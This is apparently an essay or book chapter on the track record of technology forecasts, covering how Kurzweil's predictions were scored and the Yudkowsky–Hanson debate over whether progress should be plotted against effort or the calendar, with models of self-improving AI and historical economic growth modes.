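The first three rows concern the same book and the same year, so most of the difference between them must come from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods pinned to their blouses. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked that correct by counting music players and cameras as computers.

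IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* objects to this habit because it lets Kurzweil call himself technically correct while the world looks nothing like his description. In 2005, for example, he told the TED conference that computers would disappear by 2010 and that images would be "written directly to our retina".

Some of his defences are fair. He had predicted that displays projecting images onto the eye would exist, without claiming that many people would use them, and the US Army already had some. Phone apps that translated speech were on sale by the end of 2009, though they worked badly.

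The scorers also differed in what they counted as one prediction. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives a score of 50%, although hardly anyone would have disputed the second half. A scorer who treats the sentence as one prediction gives it zero. The 2022 review was close to the second approach, and it used a list of Kurzweil's best-known predictions, which tend to be the boldest.

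Even the same ratings can give different scores, depending on how they are combined. In the 2020 exercise, 12% of the individual ratings were "true", but if one averages the ratings for each statement and rounds to the nearest point on the scale, only 3 of the 105 statements (3%) come out as true. This low count is partly a result of averaging, which pulls scores towards the middle of the scale. The share of "false" also drops, from 52% of the ratings to 32 of the 105 statements (30%).

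None of these percentages accounts for how difficult the predictions were. For example, the volunteers' top-rated prediction for 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong pointed out that the predictions for 2009 were mostly too specific for anyone to get 30% of them right by chance, and he called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with a very poor sense of his own accuracy. That assessment seems about right for 2009. The volunteers weren't experts, but there were several of them and their reputations didn't depend on the result. The predictions for 2019 did clearly worse when assessed by the same method.

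All the raters agreed that five of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 were false, and all five concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images and artificial environments that people could touch. Kurzweil was also wrong that carbon nanotubes would replace silicon. One commenter on Armstrong's first assessment thought the software predictions had done much better. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good only shortly before 2019, and hardly anyone in 1999 would have expected them from the methods of the time.

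Kurzweil may often have been right but early. If his predictions run ten years late, those for 2019 should be mostly true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he thought, they should be mostly true by 2039. Armstrong suggested scoring them again in those years. A delay of about a decade would fit the state of the chips, but a convincing sense of touch requires more than cheap computing.

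For comparison, in 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel of experts score the list for a 2002 paper. They judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright attributed the higher rate to steady trends of falling cost and rising capability in these fields, which forecasters could rely on.

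This supports Kurzweil's idea that trends in computing are a good basis for forecasts. It doesn't support the 86% score he gave his own predictions, since the experts were judging other people's work, and broad predictions about what will be invented are easier to get right than predictions about what people will commonly wear. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts also covered a more favorable period. Transistors got faster as they shrank throughout those 33 years, whereas clock speeds stopped rising five years after Kurzweil's book came out.

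### S-curves and the complexity brake

Modis objected throughout this period that exponential growth is only the early part of an S-curve. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites Modis for the warning that people who project accelerating growth tend to overlook the chance that it will flatten out. Thorstad accepts that a quantity may grow very fast for a while, but he argues that anyone who expects a Singularity must also show why the growth should continue through many more powers of ten.

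In 2010, Kurzweil still relied on his chain of S-curves and added that the end of one technology creates pressure to find the next. He now expected computing to reach its physical limits late this century.

So far neither man has been quite right about computing. Price-performance hasn't levelled off, and specialised AI chips took over from general-purpose processors much as Kurzweil would have expected. The switch kept price-performance growing, but it didn't restore the ever shorter doubling times he had projected. Pressure to replace a technology doesn't guarantee that anyone will find an equally good replacement.

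Kurzweil also narrowed the law of accelerating returns, which he applied to all of technology in 2001 but only to information technologies by 2010. When critics asked why razors with ever more blades hadn't followed an exponential, he answered that shavers were "not (yet) an information technology". The restriction is sensible, but it makes the law harder to test if a technology counts as an information technology only once it has started to grow exponentially.

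Kurzweil thought medicine was becoming an information technology, and in 2001 he predicted that within ten years it would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Life expectancy in the United States was then rising by about 0.2 years a year, and the predicted acceleration had not happened by 2011. In 2016 he expected medicine to reach that rate by about 2029.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who had also founded an institute for brain science, made a different objection with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough for a Singularity by 2045, because it would also take software as capable as the human mind, and writing that software would require a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works. They expected this understanding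 to come slowly because scientists need more and more specialised knowledge for each further step in understanding a complicated natural system, an effect they called the complexity brake.

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine within days. To show that software improves too, he cited a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than Allen and Greaves supposed. The human genome, after compression, takes up about 50 million bytes, far too few to specify trillions of connections one by one. He concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns and learn the rest from experience.

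The benchmark is weak evidence about minds because its programmers knew exactly what a correct answer was and only had to reach it sooner, while nobody in 2011 could write down what a program for general intelligence should compute. The genome argument is better, but a short description can still be very hard to understand, and biologists have had the full genome for over twenty years without being able to work out the brain's design from it. There is also good evidence of something like the brake in other fields. Thorstad mentions that American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s.

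AI researchers avoided the complexity brake by training large neural networks on enormous collections of text, which didn't require a science of the mind. Allen and Greaves were probably right that such a science would be slow to arrive and wrong that AI depended on it. Kurzweil was also wrong to expect the software to come from brain scans, but his remark that a compact design can learn most of what it needs describes these networks rather well.

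### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he has never moved the date. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges hold two-hour typed conversations with the machine and with several people and try to identify the machine.

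This was an extreme forecast at the time. Kurzweil told Science Friday that about a thousand people discussed his prediction at a Stanford conference. He recalled that they agreed it would happen, but that their average estimate was a hundred years and nobody else expected it in less than thirty. He has an interest in this account, but later surveys also show that experts were slow to move toward his date. Thorstad cites two from 2016. In one, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years. In the other, the median estimate among the most cited researchers was a 50% chance by 2050. Both dates are more than twenty years after Kurzweil's.

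AI systems in 2026 converse fluently and complete work that takes skilled people many hours, so Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI no longer looks extreme. It may still prove too early, especially if "human-level" is defined strictly. Even if the date is a few years off, Kurzweil deserves credit for coming much closer than most of the experts who thought him naive.

Even if a machine reaches human level in 2029, Kurzweil's method may not deserve the credit. It depended on $1,000 buying a brain's worth of computing by 2023, and on the software following a few years later. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, $1,000 in mid-2029 will buy only about 4% of the computing he estimated for one brain. The machine would have been built without the cheap hardware his argument relied on, and its software would have come from a source he didn't foresee.

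Kurzweil's curve was also so steep that raising the estimate of the brain's capacity from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second moves the date when hardware matches it only from 2016 to 2031. If real chips keep improving at their recent pace, the same increase moves the date from about 2025 to the early 2050s. A correct date would therefore be poor evidence for his estimate of the brain. It would also add no support for the curve, which anyone can already compare with chip prices.

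Kurzweil's broader prediction that progress in AI would follow the growth of computing power has held up. He made it when many researchers thought AI was held back by the lack of a theory of intelligence, and he correctly expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019. The broader prediction relied on a judgement about what drives AI, which he couldn't have read off a graph of prices.

The graph also left out most of the recent growth in computing power. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, while quarterly spending on AI chips, according to Epoch AI, rose about 16-fold, from under $4 billion to $60 billion. The two increases together raised the computing power sold per quarter about 40-fold. Kurzweil's equations included a term for spending, but he assumed it would grow smoothly over time. Spending jumped because a few companies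 saw what their models could do and decided to build much larger ones.

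## Yudkowsky's objection: plot results against effort, not against the calendar, 2008 to 2013

In June 2008, Yudkowsky made a broader objection to forecasts like Kurzweil's. He argued that a graph of technological progress against time is a good guide only while whoever does the improving stays much the same, and that otherwise a forecaster should plot results against the effort that produces them.

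Yudkowsky was arguing with Hanson, on the blog they then shared, about how quickly advanced AI might change the world. They later collected their debate in a book, which also includes *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's fullest statement of the objection.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky uses the term "optimization process" for anything that finds rare, good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection and engineers both do this. If somebody took a car apart and reassembled the parts at random, the result would almost never roll, let alone drive as well as the original. Optimization power is the ability to reach such unlikely results.

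Yudkowsky's post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns the idea into a number. Suppose there are $N$ possible outcomes, and $M$ of them are at least as good as the one the process achieved, judged by its own preferences. Its optimization power in bits is then

$$\log_2\frac{N}{M}$$

For example, an engineer who finds the fourth-best of 1,024 possible circuit layouts has used $\log_2(1024/4) = 8$ bits. Finding the best layout would take 10 bits, because each extra bit halves the size of the target.

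Nobody can calculate this for a real car or chip, because nobody can count all the possible designs, and Yudkowsky admits that the same is true of most real problems. One of his readers objected that the measure ignores how many attempts a process needs and depends mostly on the size of the problem. For example, a program that prefers small numbers and always prints zero has about 33 bits of optimization power on a printer limited to ten digits and about 66 on one limited to twenty, although its task is no harder.

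Others looked for a better measure than Yudkowsky's. A 2012 post, *How to measure optimisation power*, asked whether an agreed measure existed, and one commenter called Yudkowsky's "of little practical use". In 2023 two researchers listed six properties that a good measure should have and proved that any measure with all six is just the average value of the results on a different scale, so it adds very little to that average.

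Yudkowsky also came to doubt that his measure suited the study of growth, because it corresponds to little that people can observe. In 2013 he suggested, as an example, modelling the strength of chess programs as a function of computing power and the total time programmers had spent on them. Deep Blue had a chess rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion arithmetic operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, had a rating of 3,202 on a computer with about a fifth of that speed, so the improvement must have come from the software. Deep Blue's speed figure probably leaves out its special chess chips, and including them would make the software's share larger. A graph of ratings by year would not have separated the effects of hardware and software.

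### An improver that hardly changes

Yudkowsky explains why time worked as a variable in the past by separating an improver from its products. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than natural selection, but cats didn't make selection work better. Whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. Only a few products of evolution, such as cells and sexual reproduction, changed how evolution worked, and biologists divide the history of life into epochs around them.

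Human brains improved designs much faster than natural selection did. By Yudkowsky's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. People have also improved their methods, most of all through writing and science, but their brains have the same basic design as those of the first farmers.

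Discoveries make further discoveries possible, so the products can improve faster and faster even if the improver works at a constant rate. Within one epoch, a forecaster can plot progress against time because the improver does about the same amount of optimization each year. The date is a proxy for work, as it is for warmth when a grower sprays her apple trees on 1 May every year.

An AI that could rewrite its own program would have no such fixed part, because it would use whatever it learned about designing minds to improve its own. A given amount of optimization might still produce the same improvement as before, but the amount done in a year would no longer be fixed. Yudkowsky therefore accused Hanson of drawing "the wrong graph" and said the right one would show optimization power going in and optimized products coming out.

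He didn't expect every invention to have such an effect. If the next major invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the world economy would start doubling about every seven years instead of about every fifteen. An AI too weak to understand its own design would achieve nothing by trying to improve it, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. But he saw no reason to expect a self-improving AI that thinks millions of times faster than people to produce the same doubling time as the drugs.

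Hanson answered that the theory's predictions don't fit history very well. If changes to the improver matter most, the biggest jumps in growth should have come when the improver changed. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), Hanson lists five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, and counts perhaps two of them as changes of this kind. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by similar amounts, although only the arrival of humans introduced a new kind of improver. Hanson also doubted that writing had caused the spread of farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

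Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his account, and that farming hadn't occurred to him as a major innovation. In his version, farming fed more people, the surplus food supported cities, and people in cities invented writing. This order is right, since farming began thousands of years before writing, but it partly supports Hanson, because farming sped up progress by putting more brains to work without changing how any of them worked.

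Hanson's historical cases can't settle the matter, because none involves an improver that redesigned itself. His better point is that a system able to change its own design doesn't necessarily know how to improve it. A neuroscientist with a complete wiring diagram of her own brain and the tools to rewire it still might not know which connections to change.

### What Kurzweil said in 2001

The first time Yudkowsky was in the same room as Kurzweil, he asked about a graph on which $1,000 computers reached the power of one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on the same trend. He wanted to know whether it made sense to extend a trend observed among human engineers to a time when minds would have a billion times as much computing power.

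Kurzweil replied that superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond the human level) would keep Moore's Law going by developing the necessary technologies. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil saw Moore's Law as the primary phenomenon and superintelligence as a secondary one that would take whatever form kept the trend going. Kurzweil also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might rise at the same rate as the machines' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match.

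Yudkowsky warns against holding Kurzweil to an answer he improvised in 2001, and adds that Kurzweil may have changed his position later. But the forecasts Kurzweil published that year have the same problem, because they include vastly more powerful machines that barely change the trend. Kurzweil's 2005 model, in which knowledge speeds up its own growth, is closer to what Yudkowsky was asking for.

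Yudkowsky argued that each better chip requires more knowledge and better manufacturing than the last, and that Moore's Law reflects how fast human engineers have solved these problems. Faster engineers should solve them sooner. The old trend would continue unchanged only if chips became much harder to improve just when AIs took over the research, which Yudkowsky thought would be a miraculous coincidence.

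### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky compares his objection to one that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. This seemed to mean that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But Lucas wrote in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the idea of getting a permanent boom from permanent inflation had been an obvious fallacy before it somehow became a cornerstone of policy.

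Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what everyone expected, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, because employers can raise their prices before wages catch up. People expect 2% inflation, and the government lets it rise to 4%. Unemployment falls to 3%, as the old data would suggest. But then workers notice and ask for higher wages. Once everyone expects 4% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%, even though inflation is still 4%. The old data were accurate, but the relationship in them depended on expectations that the new policy changed.

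The Lucas critique is that a regularity may break when the behaviour that produced it changes. To predict a new policy's effects, economists should therefore start from things the policy doesn't alter, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and work out how people will respond.

The pattern in chips is a doubling every so many months, produced by engineers whose brains all run at about the same speed. If much faster minds did the research, forecasts based on the calendar would be as unreliable as those based on the old Phillips curve. Yudkowsky wants forecasters to ask how much research each improvement takes, because the answer wouldn't depend on how fast the researchers think.

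Yudkowsky adds that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to meet the industry's expectations of Moore's Law. The pace could then have stayed steady even if some steps were much harder than others, just as a car can keep a steady speed uphill if the driver presses harder on the accelerator. He didn't know how to check this from public data, but the industry's shared roadmaps make it plausible.

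A regularity can also survive a change in policy. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve, under its chairman Paul Volcker, turned sharply against inflation. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little evidence that this had directly shifted the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it had affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates.

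The critique gives a reason to doubt that Moore's Law would hold under new researchers, but it doesn't show that the pace would rise. Yudkowsky's case for a faster pace rests on how much faster the new researchers could think. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks minds that run a million times faster are physically possible. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and the time between Socrates's birth and Alan Turing's death would take them about 21 hours. It would be odd if they still took 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

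Yudkowsky also gives the other side's best argument, that people can count transistors but nobody has measured "difficulty" or "knowledge". Hanson, who prefers the outside view (forecasting a case from the record of similar cases), distrusted such hidden quantities for this reason.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) describes an extreme case in which everyone in the economy, including the chip engineers, is a simulated mind running on the chips the engineers make. Each doubling in chip speed still takes 18 months of the engineers' own time, but once the chips are twice as fast, those 18 months pass in nine calendar months.

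| Doubling | Engineers' time | Calendar time | Total calendar time | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months | 2 times |
| 2nd | 18 months | 9 months | 27 months | 4 times |
| 3rd | 18 months | 4.5 months | 31.5 months | 8 times |
| 4th | 18 months | 2.25 months | 33.75 months | 16 times |
| 10th | 18 months | 1 day | just under 36 months | 1,024 times |

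The calendar times add up to 36 months, however many doublings there are, so the speed would become infinite after three years.

Let $t$ be calendar time, $y$ the time researchers have experienced, and $s$ the speed of computers. In suitable units, Moore's Law for human researchers is $s = e^t$. But human brains run at a constant speed, so $y$ and $t$ have always grown together, and $s = e^y$ fits the past data equally well. Yudkowsky points out that a rule based on the number of times Mars has gone round the Sun would fit equally well too. He prefers the rule based on researchers' time because research, unlike the orbit of Mars, causes chips to improve.

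Simulated researchers experience time at a rate equal to the speed of their computers, so

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s = e^y$$

Moving the terms in $y$ to one side and integrating gives

$$e^{-y}\,dy = dt, \qquad -e^{-y} = t - c, \qquad y = -\ln(c - t)$$

where $c$ is a constant. The speed is $s = e^y = 1/(c-t)$, which becomes infinite at time $c$. Moravec had reached the same hyperbola in 1999. With a doubling time of 18 months, the equation puts infinity about 26 months away instead of 36, because the researchers now speed up continuously instead of waiting for each doubling to finish.

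The method also applies to obstacles. Yudkowsky imagines that human engineers would get stuck for ten years, from 2020 to 2030, before finding a way to make chips faster again. Simulated researchers already running 64 times faster than people would also be stuck for ten years of their own time, but only 57 days would pass on the calendar.

Yudkowsky stresses that none of this is a forecast. Infinite computing in finite time is impossible under known physics. The example also requires robots and measuring instruments to speed up along with the researchers, and it leaves out the change he considers most important, that simulated minds could be made smarter as well as faster. He thinks the hyperbolic shape itself may be wrong. He concludes from the equation only that research should go substantially faster if researchers can use their results to speed up their own thinking.

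By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected faster chips to matter much, because an AI could improve its own software or run on more of the existing computers instead of waiting years for new ones. A gain of 0.1% an hour, reinvested each time, compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than the 100-fold gain from a single investment that takes a year.

The equation also doesn't account for how research effort grew under Moore's Law. Each engineer's time passed at a constant rate, but companies kept hiring more engineers. Suppose speed $s$ equals $E^k$, where $E$ is the total research effort so far and $k$ is a constant. If speed doubled every 18 months while effort doubled every three years, $k$ is 2. A fixed number of simulated researchers would then add to $E$ at a rate proportional to $E^2$, which is still hyperbolic growth. If effort doubled as fast as speed, $k$ is 1 and growth would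 be only exponential. If effort doubled faster than speed, growth would be slower than exponential.

Yudkowsky knew that Intel's research hours and spending had grown exponentially. He reports that they grew more slowly than computing power, which would put $k$ above 1, and he cites a friend's remark that Intel doesn't employ 343 million people. He also argues that a hundred people can't do in one year what ten people can do in ten, because some discoveries have to come after others. If so, the extra researchers hired in the past contributed less than their hours suggest, and faster researchers would achieve more than the formula predicts. But his case for explosive growth in chips depends on how fast research effort grew, which economists measured only later.

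### How much chip engineers rely on their computers

One of Yudkowsky's regular critics said that Moore's Law already reinforces itself, because engineers design new chips on computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compares this to a friend who buys one $10,000 bond and then spends the $500 it pays every year. The friend earns slightly more, but his wealth doesn't grow exponentially, because he never reinvests the interest.

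Yudkowsky proposed a test in which Intel's engineers in 2008 either had to use computers from 1998 or received sealed computers from 2018 that gave them extra speed but no new knowledge. He guessed that either change would only move the doubling time from 18 months to perhaps 17 or 19. For the simulated engineers, by contrast, chips from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast. He said he was ready for anyone from Intel to correct him.

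Jed Harris, who had spent two years at Intel in process engineering, which works out how to manufacture chips, corrected him. Harris said that more computing power led to faster progress, probably almost in proportion. Chips had become hundreds of times more complex, yet designing one still took about as long, because faster computers handled the extra work. He estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make a design cycle run hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he'd had no idea that Intel relied so heavily on simulating the physics of its chips.

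But Harris was talking about chip design. The number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and improving that takes many physical experiments, most of which faster computers wouldn't shorten. Harris said he had never been a process designer and had no firm opinion about this part, but he cautiously assumed that faster computers wouldn't speed up process development at all. On that assumption, Intel would have used its future computers to try far more radical designs, while the number of transistors per chip might have grown no faster than before.

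The distinction matters a lot for the simulated researchers. Suppose that each doubling takes 12 months of thinking and simulation, which speed up with the chips, and six months of physical experiments, which don't. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second 12, the third 9 and the fourth 7.5. The doubling time approaches six months but never falls below it, so progress approaches three times its original speed. Growth stays exponential and never reaches infinity.

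Writing in 2013, Yudkowsky notes that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that researchers' time limits progress more than equipment does. But astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators. Chip factories also run day and night, so by his reasoning, equipment may seriously limit progress in chips. He expects an AI held back by slow equipment to focus on building faster equipment, though he accepts that this would take longer than rewriting software.

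Harris's account weakens Yudkowsky's contrast between past and future. If computers already did much of the design work, Moore's Law was never the result of human thought at a constant speed, and the data already included some of the feedback. The account also supports Yudkowsky's main claim, because it implies that the pace of chip design depends on how fast the work gets done rather than on the passage of time itself.

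Yudkowsky then asked whether Moore's Law would slow down, since Intel's engineers needed fast processors and clock speeds had stopped rising. Harris thought Intel could keep up for about ten years by spreading its simulations over more processors. Transistor counts did later start to double more slowly, but that doesn't settle who was right, because smaller transistors had also become harder to make.

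### The weak inside view

Later in 2008, Yudkowsky called the kind of forecast he was defending the "weak inside view". It starts from the causes of a trend but predicts only the direction of a change. He would predict that progress should speed up at some point, but not that the doubling time should halve. He trusted such a forecast over an extended trend line only if it reached a deeper level of causes and nearly all the evidence about those causes pointed the same way.

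Yudkowsky's objection still allowed for extrapolating many trends. In 2008 he said he wouldn't bet against someone who extended Moore's Law to 2015, since the same sort of engineers would be doing the work. But he accepted that a trend could break even when its causes stayed much the same, as house prices had when they fell after years of rising.

Russell Wallace, a reader of the blog, thought the graph was still the better guide. He argued that each generation of chips poses harder problems than the last, because engineers solve the easy ones first, so they need more machine intelligence every time just to keep the doubling time the same. This could explain why, as Kurzweil had suggested, difficulty rises as fast as the ability to overcome it. Wallace added that people had understood this only in hindsight, and took that as a warning against reasoning from causes. He didn't expect Moore's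 Law to last forever, but he didn't foresee a time when another method would be more reliable. In his view, people who followed the graph had done well, and those who planned for faster or slower progress had done badly.

Yudkowsky answered that minds running on computers a million times faster than a brain could do ten million years of human thinking in ten years. On Wallace's graph, chips would be only a hundred times faster after those ten years. Yudkowsky found this so implausible that he didn't know how to take the disagreement further.

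Wallace was right that growing difficulty can cancel out growing ability, and the history of chips may well be an example. But it would be surprising if difficulty and ability kept cancelling exactly while the researchers became a million times faster. He also overstated how well trend lines had predicted, as the failed forecasts of clock speeds show.

Yudkowsky wondered how forecasts based on causes had done in the past when they contradicted a trend, and he had trouble thinking of any cases. Moore's 1975 forecast of slower growth is a good one. Engineers also understood what would eventually stop clock speeds from rising, and demographers in 1960 had no reason to expect population growth to keep accelerating. In all three cases, knowing the cause was enough to predict the direction of the change but not its date.

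In all these cases, growth slowed down. The forecasters had found something that was running out or a limit that was getting closer. Yudkowsky was predicting faster growth from a kind of researcher that didn't yet exist, so these successes support his method more than his conclusion.

### When causes do give a date

Sometimes people understand a process well enough to predict when its behaviour will change. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi tested in Chicago in December 1942. Fermi had a control rod pulled out of the reactor in steps. After each step, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Before the last step, he announced that this time the number would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

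Fermi knew that the neutrons would keep multiplying, whereas anyone extending the earlier graph would have expected them to level off again. He had calculated how many new neutrons each one would produce on average. That number had just risen to 1.0006, and any value above 1 means exponential growth. He also knew that a small share of the neutrons come out after a delay, which kept the growth slow enough to control. If the number had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

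Nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim to. He hoped a formal model could settle a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether an AI's self-improvement would run away or fizzle out. He thought it would run away, but he didn't think a model could predict when, and he put no narrow range on the date. His best guess was 45 years earlier than that of his colleague Carl Shulman, and they had discussed the question often enough that the gap troubled him.

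He objected to forecasts like Moravec's for the same reason. Moore's Law might predict when a certain amount of computing becomes affordable, but nobody knew how much an AI would need, and "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number". (He returned to this objection in a 2021 essay about forecasts that compare AI with the brain.)

His alternative has a similar gap, because plotting results against effort requires measuring the effort, and there is no agreed way to measure optimization power. Researchers' hours, research spending and computing power are possible substitutes, but they can grow at very different rates. Computing power could double in a year when the number of researchers hardly changed, so the choice of substitute may matter as much as the choice between effort and the calendar. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited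 data, and that curves nobody can observe directly leave plenty of room for mistakes.

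## Hanson's defence of trends and forecasts for the whole economy, 1998 to 2021

Hanson relied on the outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar cases, instead of on unmeasured quantities like optimization power. Yudkowsky took the inside view when he worked through the details of a specific case, that of researchers who run on their own chips.

Some of the best evidence for the outside view comes from people's plans. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average and took 56. Even assuming everything went as badly as it could, they predicted only 49 days. A supervisor who knew only how long earlier theses had taken would probably have made a better prediction. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had recommended forecasting from similar past cases in a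 1979 paper, and Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that the method has since spread to project management and the forecasting of current affairs.

Unlike a supervisor, who can look up hundreds of old theses, Hanson had only one history of the world economy, so he had to divide it into periods to get several cases.

### Hunting, farming and industry

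Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes. For the time before humans, he uses the brain size of the largest animals as a rough stand-in for output. The figures below are from his 2000 revision.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the mode before | Growth in world output due to the mode |
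|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | Over 580-fold by 2000 |

In this model, a new mode starts as a tiny part of the old economy and keeps growing at its own rate until it dominates. If the old mode produces $x$ and the new one $y$, total output is

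$$(x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

With $a = 1$ the model adds the two. A larger $a$ makes the switch more sudden, and an $a$ near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson's best fit has $a = 2.4$ for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and $a = 0.094$ for industry, which helped farming more than it replaced it. The industrial transition in the model is so slow that it only reaches its midpoint in 2020, which is how industry can have a doubling time of 6.3 years when the actual economy was doubling about every 15.

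If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three factors in the table, its doubling time will be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson's later post *Testing My Growth Model* gives a little looser forecast that within a century or so, the economy should change over about five years to a mode in which it doubles every month or faster. He thought computers replacing most human labour was a likely cause.

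The outside view led Hanson to a wilder forecast than most inside views do. The forecast doesn't depend on time alone. Time is the variable within each growth mode, but the switch to the next mode depends on how much the economy has grown. Hanson suggests that some ways of growing are impossible until the economy reaches a certain size. The weakest part of the forecast was the date of the switch. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, one way of counting them puts the next switch in 2067, 2075 or 2120, depending on which earlier mode is used for comparison. Another way gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, and the first two of those dates had passed before he revised the paper.

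### Three jumps, one of them in animal brains

The forecast is based on three jumps in growth rates. Only two of them, the jumps to farming and to industry, are changes in the growth of world output. The other is the difference between the growth rate of animal brains and that of human output.

The close agreement between the jumps also depends on the formula. When Hanson simply added exponentials together, he needed four of them, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. That makes the last two jumps only 15-fold and 4-fold, and the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, with an average error of 1.8% for the simple sum and 1.7% for the formula with $a$, which Hanson preferred.

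The simple sum did better in his own test. He refitted both models using only data up to 1900 and used them to predict growth over the next hundred years. The simple sum predicted a 35-fold increase and the preferred model a 22-fold increase, while the actual increase was 37-fold. The preferred model's formula implies that world output would then grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but by Roodman's figures it only doubled.

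Hanson was more careful than the precision of "1.3 to 2.3 weeks" suggests. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days. That caution seems about right, because two or three cases are enough to show that growth rates have jumped before, which someone who looked only at the last century might overlook, but far too few to predict how big the next jump will be.

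Roodman also points out that extending the pattern leads to infinity. If the economy doubled nine times at 2.3 weeks each, that growth mode would last about five months. The mode after that, 150 times faster, would double output in under three hours and end in a day. Hanson expected growth to hit physical limits within a few decades at most after the next mode arrived.

### Test near, apply far

Hanson answers Yudkowsky's demand for causes with a rule about which ideas to trust. In "Test Near, Apply Far", a 2008 post reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, he argues that because new theories and abstractions are very easy to invent, people should first test them on familiar matters, where data is plentiful, and then use the ones that pass to forecast distant or strange things. By this rule, people shouldn't apply the concept of optimization power to superintelligence until somebody has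 used it to explain something ordinary, such as the growth of an industry, better than existing economics does.

Hanson's theory of growth, much like Kurzweil's, starts from tools that people use to improve other tools. Sometimes a group of tools improves together very quickly, but these bursts usually run out, and he counts no more than three in history that changed the world economy's growth rate for long. To test the idea of runaway self-improvement, he asks what would have happened to a team that set out to start such a burst.

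The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came close to doing this. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It foresaw what computers would become years before almost anyone else, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that a small team can't get far ahead with a few big ones. He sees no reason to think a small team of AIs would do better.

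Yudkowsky replied that human brains did the work in all the familiar cases, so many different abstractions fit those cases equally well and would give different predictions only once the brains changed. He thought Engelbart failed because better tools did little to improve the minds that designed them.

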